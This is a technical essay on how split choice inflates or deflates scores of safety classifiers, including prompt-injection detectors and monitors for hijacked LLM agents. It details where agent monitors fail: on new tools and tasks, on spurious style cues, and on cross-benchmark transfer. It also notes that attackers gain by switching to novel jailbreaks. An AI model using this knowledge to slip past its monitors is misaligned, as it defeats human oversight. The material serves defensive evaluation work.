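The preprint *Gate AI* estimates leakage from the gap in F1 between ordinary and grouped folds but does not report the size of that gap. Constellation Network's own account of the results, *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), does not report it either.

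The company does publish a leave-one-dataset-out result. On 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, F1 fell from 97.4% in ordinary cross-validation to 94.6%. This looks mild next to Fomin's gaps, but about 73% of the prompts are attacks, and on such data F1 hardly reacts to false alarms. In ordinary cross-validation, the detector had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 1.0%. Two very different changes would both produce an F1 of 94.6%:

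| What changed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary cross-validation) | 95.4% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Only the missed attacks | 90% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Only the false alarms | 95.4% | 17% | 0.6% |

Without the two rates, a reader can't tell whether the detector held up well or would bury its operators in false alarms.

The test was also easier than Fomin's in one respect, because Constellation Network retrained only the final stage of a multi-stage detector for each dataset it left out. If the earlier stages had trained on that dataset, it was not entirely new to the detector. The preprint adds that some of these public datasets were almost certainly in the pretraining data of the language models that modern detectors build on, and no split of the benchmark can remove that overlap.

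### Toxins from unfamiliar clusters

Khan ran both kinds of split on the 854 proteins in SafeBench-Seq, half of them toxins. The program CD-HIT grouped the proteins into 597 clusters at 40% sequence identity. The random split had 171 test proteins, and the cluster split, which kept every cluster whole, had 146.

| Classifier | ROC AUC, random | ROC AUC, clusters | True positive rate at 1% false positives, random | The same, clusters |
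|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.953 | 0.919 | 0.267 | 0.121 |
| Logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.871 | 0.198 | 0.095 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.898 | 0.865 | 0.151 | 0.083 |

Khan describes the fall in ROC AUC as roughly 4 to 8 points, but the table shows 3.0 to 3.4. The random forest's 95% intervals, 0.917 to 0.979 and 0.866 to 0.961, overlap considerably. If the two test sets are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 2. All three classifiers fell by a similar amount, but they share the same test proteins, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate confirmations. Despite the reference to cluster-aware intervals in the paper's title, the intervals are probably also too narrow, because the bootstrap resamples single proteins.

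The test sets are too small to support the much larger drop, of roughly half, in the true positive rate at 1% false positives. With about 73 negatives (harmless proteins), a single false positive gives a rate of 1.4%. Khan takes the first point on the ROC curve at or above 1%, where the classifier flags its first negative, so the reported figure is the share of toxins that score at least as high as the highest-scoring negative. One odd protein in either test set could account for the whole difference. The random forest's intervals, 0.200 to 0.844 for the random split and 0.067 to 0.296 for the clusters, show how unstable the figure is.

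Two details in the paper are further reasons for caution. Each true positive rate should be a whole number of toxins divided by the number in the test set. The random-split rates fit this, as 23, 17 and 13 out of 86. No possible number of test toxins fits all three cluster-split rates, so at least one must be interpolated or wrong. Khan also reports that classifiers using only the amino acid composition scored close to chance. That is hard to reconcile with a ROC AUC of 0.919, because almost all the other features can be calculated from a protein's composition and length.

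A small gap would not be surprising here. The 854 proteins fall into 597 clusters, so at least 340 proteins must be alone in their cluster, and a random split had few close relatives to separate. CD-HIT's greedy method also doesn't guarantee that proteins in different clusters are less than 40% identical, contrary to what the paper states, so some leakage may remain in the cluster split.

### Agent monitors on new tasks

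Two studies of monitors for hijacked agents got opposite results on new tasks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions based on 80 tasks, such as managing files or searching the web. A random split puts sessions of the same task in both the training and test sets. A task-disjoint split uses 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for validation and the remaining 20% (16 tasks) for testing.

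Zavrak compared metadata features with content features. The metadata features are the tool names, the length of each response and a number computed from the arguments of each call. The content features are embeddings of the arguments and responses.

| Features | ROC AUC, random split | ROC AUC, new tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 |

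Different tasks use different tools, so the monitor can identify the task from the metadata. Zavrak concludes that the monitor memorised tasks instead of learning what an attack looks like. But recognising the task helps only if some tasks have a larger share of attacked sessions than others, or if attacks on the same task leave the same traces. The study doesn't separate these two possibilities.

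The size of the larger gap is also uncertain. Zavrak averaged three runs, and the score of 0.640 has a standard deviation of 0.106. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the average extends from about 0.38 to 0.90. The gap for content features is more certain because those scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.023 on new tasks.

Even the lower content score may be inflated. The benign sessions come from eight language models, but all the attacks target one of them, GLM-4-Flash, so a monitor could raise its score by recognizing that model's writing style. Zavrak found that the metadata don't identify the model but acknowledges that the content might. Splitting by task can't remove this cue because it is present in every task.

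Combining sources can also raise a score. One of Zavrak's monitors had a ROC AUC of 0.917 on new tasks in RAS-Eval and 0.762 on a second dataset, ATBench. When Zavrak pooled the two, added 832 benign sessions from a third source and split the data at random, the ROC AUC was 0.971. Every session from the third source is benign, so the monitor can score higher by recognising the source, as in Fomin's collection. Zavrak warns that this may partly explain the result and doesn't present it as an improvement.

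Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors on new tasks, using AgentDrift's synthetic sessions, and found no clear change. On 35 unseen tasks, the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts gained 2.3 points and the detector that reads the sequence of calls lost 2.0, but both intervals include zero. A classifier that used only tool counts, which are similar to Zavrak's metadata, had a ROC AUC of 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on new tasks.

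Abbasi and colleagues also grouped AgentDrift sessions by "world", the invented user, company, contacts and date that each session uses. In the standard split, 99.3% of test sessions share their world with a training session, which could be a serious leak. To test this, they kept each world on one side of the split, using five different splits and five detectors. None of the 25 comparisons showed a detectable fall in scores.

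In the AgentDrift dataset, all tasks in a domain, such as banking or email, use the same tools, so every tool in the test sessions has appeared in training even when the task is new. In RAS-Eval, the tools vary with the task, so a new task can lack the features the monitor relied on.

### Agent monitors on new tools

Each of AgentDrift's 103 tools belongs to only one of five domains, so leaving a domain out of training also removes all its tools. Abbasi and colleagues left out each domain in turn. The table compares the ROC AUC on each domain under the standard split with the ROC AUC when that domain was left out.

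| Domain | Behaviour: standard | Left out | Behaviour and tool counts: standard | Left out | Sequence of calls: standard | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.793 | 0.808 | 0.786 | 0.745 | 0.916 | 0.639 |
| Banking | 0.832 | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.915 | 0.736 |
| Web | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.927 | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.726 |
| Email | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.894 | 0.739 | 0.966 | 0.671 |
| Coding | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.814 | 0.944 | 0.695 |

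On the standard split, the sequence detector is the best of the three in every domain except web, where it nearly ties for first. When the domain is unfamiliar, it is the worst in all five, and the simplest detector, which uses only behaviour, is the best. Choosing a detector by its score on the standard split would therefore mean choosing the one that performs worst with new tools.

The reversal happens because new tools give the detectors inputs that they never trained on. The sequence detector represents every unfamiliar tool with one special token, which never appears in training, so the detector never learns proper values for it. For the detector with tool counts, a session made up of new tools has a count of zero for every tool it knows. This adds the same amount to every session's score, which doesn't by itself change the ranking but pushes many harmless sessions over the threshold.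 Its false positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. The ranking also gets worse, because it now depends only on the behavioural weights, which training had tuned to work together with the tool counts.

A separate test shows that the missing tools matter even when the domain stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of the tool names from the detectors in the standard test set:

| Share of tool calls with a known tool | Behaviour | Behaviour and tool counts | Sequence of calls |
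|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 | Not stated |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

By the time about half of the calls involve unknown tools, the tool counts have stopped helping.

This failure is easy to fix, unlike the one Fomin found. During training, Abbasi and colleagues replaced 20% of the tool names with the token for unfamiliar tools, so that the sequence detector learned to handle it. The detector's ROC AUC on the left-out domains rose to between 0.747 and 0.870, and its score on the standard split didn't fall. With a similar change, the detector that uses tool counts performed almost as well as the behavioural detector.

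Thresholds were harder to repair, and a good ranking on new data doesn't mean that the old threshold still works. One detector turns each step into an embedding, so it has no untrained inputs. Its ROC AUC was at least 0.904 in every left-out domain, but its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and its recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0% in the other two.

Completely separate toolsets are an extreme case. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one group of tasks at a time in AgentDojo, whose sessions are recordings of real agent runs, the behavioural detector did not consistently overtake the detector with tool counts. They had not predicted the reversal between the sequence detector and the detector with tool counts, and they call it exploratory.

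### Agent monitors on a new benchmark

In the hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. For comparison, they trained and tested the same designs on AgentDojo alone, using cross-validation that kept each user task in one fold.

| Detector | ROC AUC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | ROC AUC on AgentDojo, trained within it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
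| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors performed detectably better than chance. At its AgentDrift threshold, the detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The second column shows that most of these designs can learn to detect hijacking in AgentDojo, so the features were not simply too weak, though that may be partly true of the behavioural detector.

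The full-text detector had a ROC AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift's standard split and at least 0.980 on every left-out domain, but only 0.520 on AgentDojo. A language model generated AgentDrift's sessions, using a different template for each category. The word "2026", for example, appears in 74% of benign training sessions and 5% of hijacked ones. Such cues appear in all five domains, so testing on a left-out domain can't show whether a detector relies on them.

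The score of 0.996 within AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed phrases from the attacks appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones, and a rule that searches only for these phrases has a ROC AUC of 0.998. Keeping user tasks together does not fix this, because the same phrases recur in every task.

Results within AgentDojo also depend on how sessions are grouped into folds. When Abbasi and colleagues grouped hijacked sessions by the attacker's goal instead of the user's task, the first three detectors in the table scored 0.645 to 0.719, compared with 0.741 to 0.840 before. The full-text detector's score hardly changed, at 0.987.

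AlignmentCheck, the monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did far better on AgentDojo. Its ROC AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, without training on either benchmark. This suggests that the task is feasible and that the other detectors failed because of what they had learned from AgentDrift. But Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

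The transfer test changes the tools, the tasks, the style of attack and the definition of a hijack at once. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues therefore can't say which difference lowers the scores. They also tested only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction.

### Why some gaps are large and others small

| Classifier | Kept apart | ROC AUC, related cases on both sides | ROC AUC, kept apart | Positives in test data |
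|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts, AgentDrift | Tasks | 0.777 | 0.788 | 52% |
| Random forest for toxins | Clusters | 0.953 | 0.919 | About 50% |
| Probes for malicious prompts | Datasets | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.829 to 0.920 | 47% |
| Content monitor, RAS-Eval | Tasks | 0.992 | 0.891 | 86% |
| Metadata monitor, RAS-Eval | Tasks | 0.898 | 0.640 | 86% |
| Sequence of calls, AgentDrift | Domains and their tools | 0.915 to 0.966 | 0.639 to 0.736 | 40% to 52% |
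| Full text, AgentDojo | Benchmarks | 0.996 | 0.520 | 85% |

The kind of group is a poor predictor of the size of the gap, since testing on new tasks lowered scores by almost nothing in AgentDrift and by up to 25.8 points in RAS-Eval. The gap depends on whether the classifier relies on something that predicts the label in familiar groups but not in new ones. The source of a prompt does this in Fomin's collection, and tool names appear to do it in RAS-Eval. The worlds in AgentDrift have different users and companies, but these details apparently barely predict whether a session is hijacked, so a detector gains nothing from recognising them.

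The drop also depends on which features the classifier uses. On the same sessions and splits, the score of Zavrak's metadata monitor fell two and a half times as much as the content monitor's. The behavioural detector's score barely fell on new domains because it never used tool names.

If scores fall only slightly when related cases are kept apart, the classifier may have learned something general, or the training and test sets may share the same misleading cue. The full-text detector's scores on AgentDrift's left-out domains looked like convincing evidence of a general skill, but its results on AgentDojo weakened that evidence.

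All of these test sets contain a far larger share of positives than an operator would see. This doesn't affect the gaps in ROC AUC, but it obscures how they would affect alerts. The best monitor in Zavrak's study, a set of decision trees using content features, had a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1% on new tasks. Its precision would be about 99% on data with 86% attacks, but 1.3% at the chat service's prevalence of 0.1%.

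Fomin's Llama probe had a ROC AUC of 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets, but it caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks when the false positive rate was held to 0.4%. At that threshold, if 1 conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 5% of the conversations it flagged would be jailbreaks.

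## Choosing a split that matches the intended use

Keeping related cases on the same side of the split can also make a score too low. If most attackers on the chat service copy published jailbreaks, most new attacks will resemble training cases, and a cluster split leaves such attacks out of the test. The usual reply is that operators worry most about attacks nobody has seen before. A random split hardly tests for those, because nearly every positive in the test set may have a related case in the training data.

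A simple calculation shows when each argument is right. Call a positive familiar if its similarity to some training case exceeds the similarity threshold, and novel otherwise. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of familiar positives and 40% of novel ones. If s is the share of new positives that are novel, then

recall in use = (1 − s) × 0.95 + s × 0.40

The table applies this to the chat service's 1,000 positives, with a false positive rate of 1%.

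| Novel share | Recall in use | Positives missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 50 | 8.7% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 160 | 7.8% |
| 80% | 0.51 | 490 | 4.9% |
| 100% | 0.40 | 600 | 3.8% |

A random split whose test positives are almost all familiar would give a recall of about 0.95, and a cluster split would give 0.40. If 20% of new positives are novel, the random split's estimate is 11 points too high and the cluster split's is 44 points too low. If 80% are novel, the random split's estimate is 44 points too high and the cluster split's is 11 points too low.

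### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have studied this problem in the most detail. To map forest biomass, for example, they measure it at a limited number of places and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a random split puts similar places in both the training and test data. Spatial cross-validation, the geographic version of a cluster split, keeps each block of land in a single fold or removes all training points within some distance of a test point.

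The choice of split can change the result a great deal. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a world map of soil worms whose R², the share of variation the model explains, was 0.46 with random cross-validation and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They drew 500 cells from it, trained a model on them, and compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the model's actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells.

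Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the cells were spread over the whole area, but it overestimated performance when they were clustered. Two spatial methods underestimated it in every case. They kept test cells about 350 km from the training cells, whereas with 500 cells scattered at random, an average place on the map is only about 30 km from the nearest cell. The spatial methods therefore tested a much harder task than making the map.

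Wadoux and colleagues conclude that nobody should use spatial cross-validation to estimate a map's accuracy. They recommend testing on a probability sample, which is a set of new places chosen at random from the whole area with known chances of selection. Some of these places will be close to training points and others far away, in the same proportions as on the map, so the estimate needs no adjustment for similarity. The equivalent for the chat service is to label a random or weighted sample of live conversations, but this covers only the attacks people are sending now.

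The experiment shows that a strict split can be too pessimistic. It gives less support for using random splits with safety classifiers, because their positive examples often come from a few templates or datasets, and random cross-validation also failed on clustered data of this kind.

### Matching the distances found in use

Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a compromise in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* that makes the test about as hard as the real task. Their method holds out one point at a time and removes just enough of the training points near it. This makes the distances between test points and their nearest training points match those between places on the map and their nearest training points. By default, at least half of the training points stay in each round, according to Milà's software documentation, *nndm*.

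This requires training one model per point. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the idea to ordinary folds, which cut the computing time for 4,000 clustered points from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. Their method works as follows:

1. For each place where the model will make a prediction, find the distance to the nearest training point. These distances are the target.
2. For each training point, find the distance to the nearest other training point. If these distances are not significantly shorter than the target, use random folds and stop.
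3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters by location. Do this many times, with numbers of clusters ranging from the number of folds up to the number of points.
4. For each grouping, assign the clusters to folds so that neighbouring clusters tend to land in different folds. A few large clusters produce folds that are far apart, while many small ones produce nearly random folds.
5. For each candidate set of folds, find the distance from every test point to its nearest training point.
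6. Choose the candidate whose distances best match the target.

To measure the match, let G(r) be the share of points whose nearest training point is within distance r. The mismatch is the area between the curve for the folds and the curve for actual use:

W = ∫ |G_folds(r) − G_use(r)| dr

If both sets have the same number of points, W is the average difference between the two sorted lists of distances. Linnenbrink and colleagues tested only geographic distances, but the same idea could be applied to prompts by using one minus their similarity as the distance. The table shows a small invented example:

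| Set of prompts | Distance to nearest training prompt, sorted | W |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in use (the target) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | – |
| Random folds | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Folds from a few large clusters | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Folds from many smaller clusters | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.02 |

The random folds are too easy by the same amount that the folds from large clusters are too hard. The method would select the last row.

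Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on a simulated variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with five patterns of training points. Matched folds estimated the error reasonably accurately for all five. Random folds failed when the points were clustered, and spatial folds usually overestimated the error. Across all the candidate folds, W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how wrong the estimate was. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, W explained only 28%. Matched folds were also too optimistic there when the points were strongly clustered, so distance is only a rough measure of how hard a prediction is.

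Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer later repeated the Amazon experiment with two more patterns of training points. Matched folds again worked well, except when the model had to predict conditions in a completely separate region. In that case, even matched and spatial folds overestimated accuracy, because the new region differed too much from anything in the training data. The researchers advise limiting predictions and accuracy estimates to places that resemble the training data. The same problem could affect safety classifiers, so a cluster split may still overstate recall on an entirely new kind of attack.

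Distance matching also requires knowing where the model will be used. The operator of a chat service can't list next month's attacks the way a mapmaker can list every cell on a map. Linnenbrink and colleagues say their method can't be used if the prediction area is unknown before training, and that a large change in the area may require a new evaluation.

### Performance as a function of similarity

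An evaluator who doesn't know the mix of familiar and novel cases can report a score for each level of similarity. The simplest way is to sort the test cases from a random split by similarity to their nearest training case. Lavertu and colleagues, who developed the splitting program Refnd, did this for two models that predict how strongly a peptide acts against bacteria. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured strength.

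| Nearest training peptide | Test peptides | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50% identical | 231 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| At least 80% identical | 1,494 | 0.631 | 0.729 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, since a 95% interval for the 0.448 correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.55. Similarity may not explain all of the gap, because a correlation also depends on how much the measured strengths vary within each group. The paper's conclusion reports a wider gap, 0.42 against 0.77, which doesn't match either model in the paper's table.

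The neural network's lead over the linear model is about twice as large on familiar peptides as on novel ones. When Refnd kept related peptides apart, the lead disappeared, with average correlations of 0.505 for the network and 0.516 for the linear model. The best model can therefore depend on how many future cases will be novel.

Sorting the test cases requires no retraining, but a random split may contain very few novel positives. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by making many splits. Its method, SPECTRA, links similar cases, picks a case at random, and deletes each of its linked neighbours with probability p. It repeats this until it has picked or deleted every case, then divides the picked cases into 80% for training and 20% for testing. At p = 0 this is a random split, and at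 p = 1 no two remaining cases are linked. SPECTRA raises p in steps of 0.05, trains and tests the model on three splits at each step, and plots the scores as a curve.

In one test, Ektefaie and colleagues used models to predict from DNA whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin. Logistic regression had a ROC AUC above 0.9 on random splits but only about 0.5, no better than chance, when the training and test data had no mutations in common. Some neural networks stayed above 0.7. The researchers explain that resistance comes from a few common mutations, which account for much of it, and many rare ones, which can be more common in particular regions. Good results from logistic regression had supported the development of commercial tests, which later turned out to misclassify resistance in large groups of patients in some regions.

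Part of the fall in such a curve may come from having less training data, because a higher p deletes more cases. Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, avoid this by splitting along connected components, which deletes nothing. They test a model at several similarity thresholds and then average the scores, weighting each by the share of cases in use that have about that similarity to the training data:

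expected score = Σ (share of cases at similarity level b) × (score at level b)

The recall formula for familiar and novel positives is the same weighted average with two levels. SPECTRA also summarises its curve by the area under it, but this gives every value of p the same weight, whatever the mix of cases in use. An evaluator using the weighted average can try a different forecast of that mix by changing the weights, without retraining any model.

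Suppose a second classifier catches 85% of familiar positives and 60% of novel ones, compared with 95% and 40% for the first. The second has higher recall if more than a third of future positives are novel. To choose the one with higher recall, an operator only needs to know whether the share of novel positives is above or below one third, not its exact value.

Fernández-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked their estimates against results from actual use. The estimates may also be somewhat pessimistic, because the score for a threshold of 0.8 comes from test cases with any similarity below 0.8, and many of these may be harder than the cases near 0.8 that the score represents.

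### Why the novel share is hard to know

The operator's records understate the share of novel attacks because the classifier misses more of them. If half of the chat service's 1,000 positives are novel, the classifier catches 475 familiar ones and 200 novel ones, so only 30% of the confirmed positives are novel. Dividing each count by the classifier's recall on that type of attack would recover the true share, but this requires a good estimate of recall on novel attacks and would still omit any kind of attack that the classifier never catches.

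A random sample of traffic avoids this bias, but 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten positives. If five of them were novel, the 95% interval for the novel share would be 19% to 81%, almost the whole range between the two examples above.

Attackers can also change the share of novel prompts on purpose, whereas forests don't change in response to a map's errors. If an attacker gets three tries and the classifier's decisions on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 14% with familiar prompts and 94% with novel ones. Attackers therefore have a strong reason to switch to novel prompts and share any that work. Those prompts may soon be common in the traffic, but they remain novel to the classifier until someone retrains it.

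No fixed test set can fully represent an attacker who keeps adjusting prompts until one succeeds. Fomin describes leave-one-dataset-out testing as a measure of static change that complements tests with adaptive attackers. An operator who expects determined attackers should plan for a novel share near 100% and hire people to attack the system.

### Splits by time

In a split by time, the classifier is trained on cases from before a certain date and tested on later ones. If the records are complete, the test data contain the same mixture of old and new attacks that the operator would have faced, so nobody has to guess what share of attacks would be new. The test data also reflect changes in ordinary traffic, which affect the false positive rate.

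Newer cases can still resemble the training data. *Estimating the Generalisability of Machine Learning Models in Drug Discovery* points out that chemists often develop new drugs for old targets or from old chemical scaffolds. In two date-based splits of data on how small molecules bind to proteins, Ektefaie and colleagues found that 76% and 70% of the test cases were similar to a training case. This overlap does no harm if the aim is to predict performance over the next few months, but it makes the score misleading as evidence about novel cases.

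Sorting the later cases by similarity gives both kinds of information. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes a test of programs that predict the joint structure of a protein and a bound molecule. The programs' success rate fell almost linearly as similarity to the training data decreased. Below 80% similarity, the success rate was noticeably lower than the 80% to 90% most studies report.

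When positives are rare, a single later month may contain only a few, and most of those could come from one campaign. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates is better, such as training on data through June and testing on July, then training through July and testing on August. The split has to use the dates when people sent the prompts, because a dataset published this year may contain jailbreaks that are several years old.

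### Which split answers which question

| Split | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with copies removed | How well will the classifier do on more cases from the same sources, in the same proportions? | Most test cases may have close relatives in the training data |
| Grouped by user or template | How well will it do on a new user or a new template? | Groups nobody recorded can still leak, and different templates may be alike |
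| Similarity threshold | How well will it do on cases unlike any training case? | The answer depends on the similarity measure, and is too low if most new cases are familiar |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | How well will it do on a source with its own style, collection method and labelling rules? | There are often few datasets, and two of them may share content |
| By time | How well would it have done in the period after training? | The next period may differ, especially if attackers adapt |

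The positives and negatives may need different splits. Attackers have a reason to write unfamiliar prompts, but most harmless users will probably keep asking much the same questions. An operator could measure recall on held-out templates and the false positive rate on a random sample of recent traffic, using the same classifier and threshold for both. Holding out whole clusters of ordinary questions as well could overstate the false positive rate. The precision formula can combine the two rates because it takes each as a separate input.
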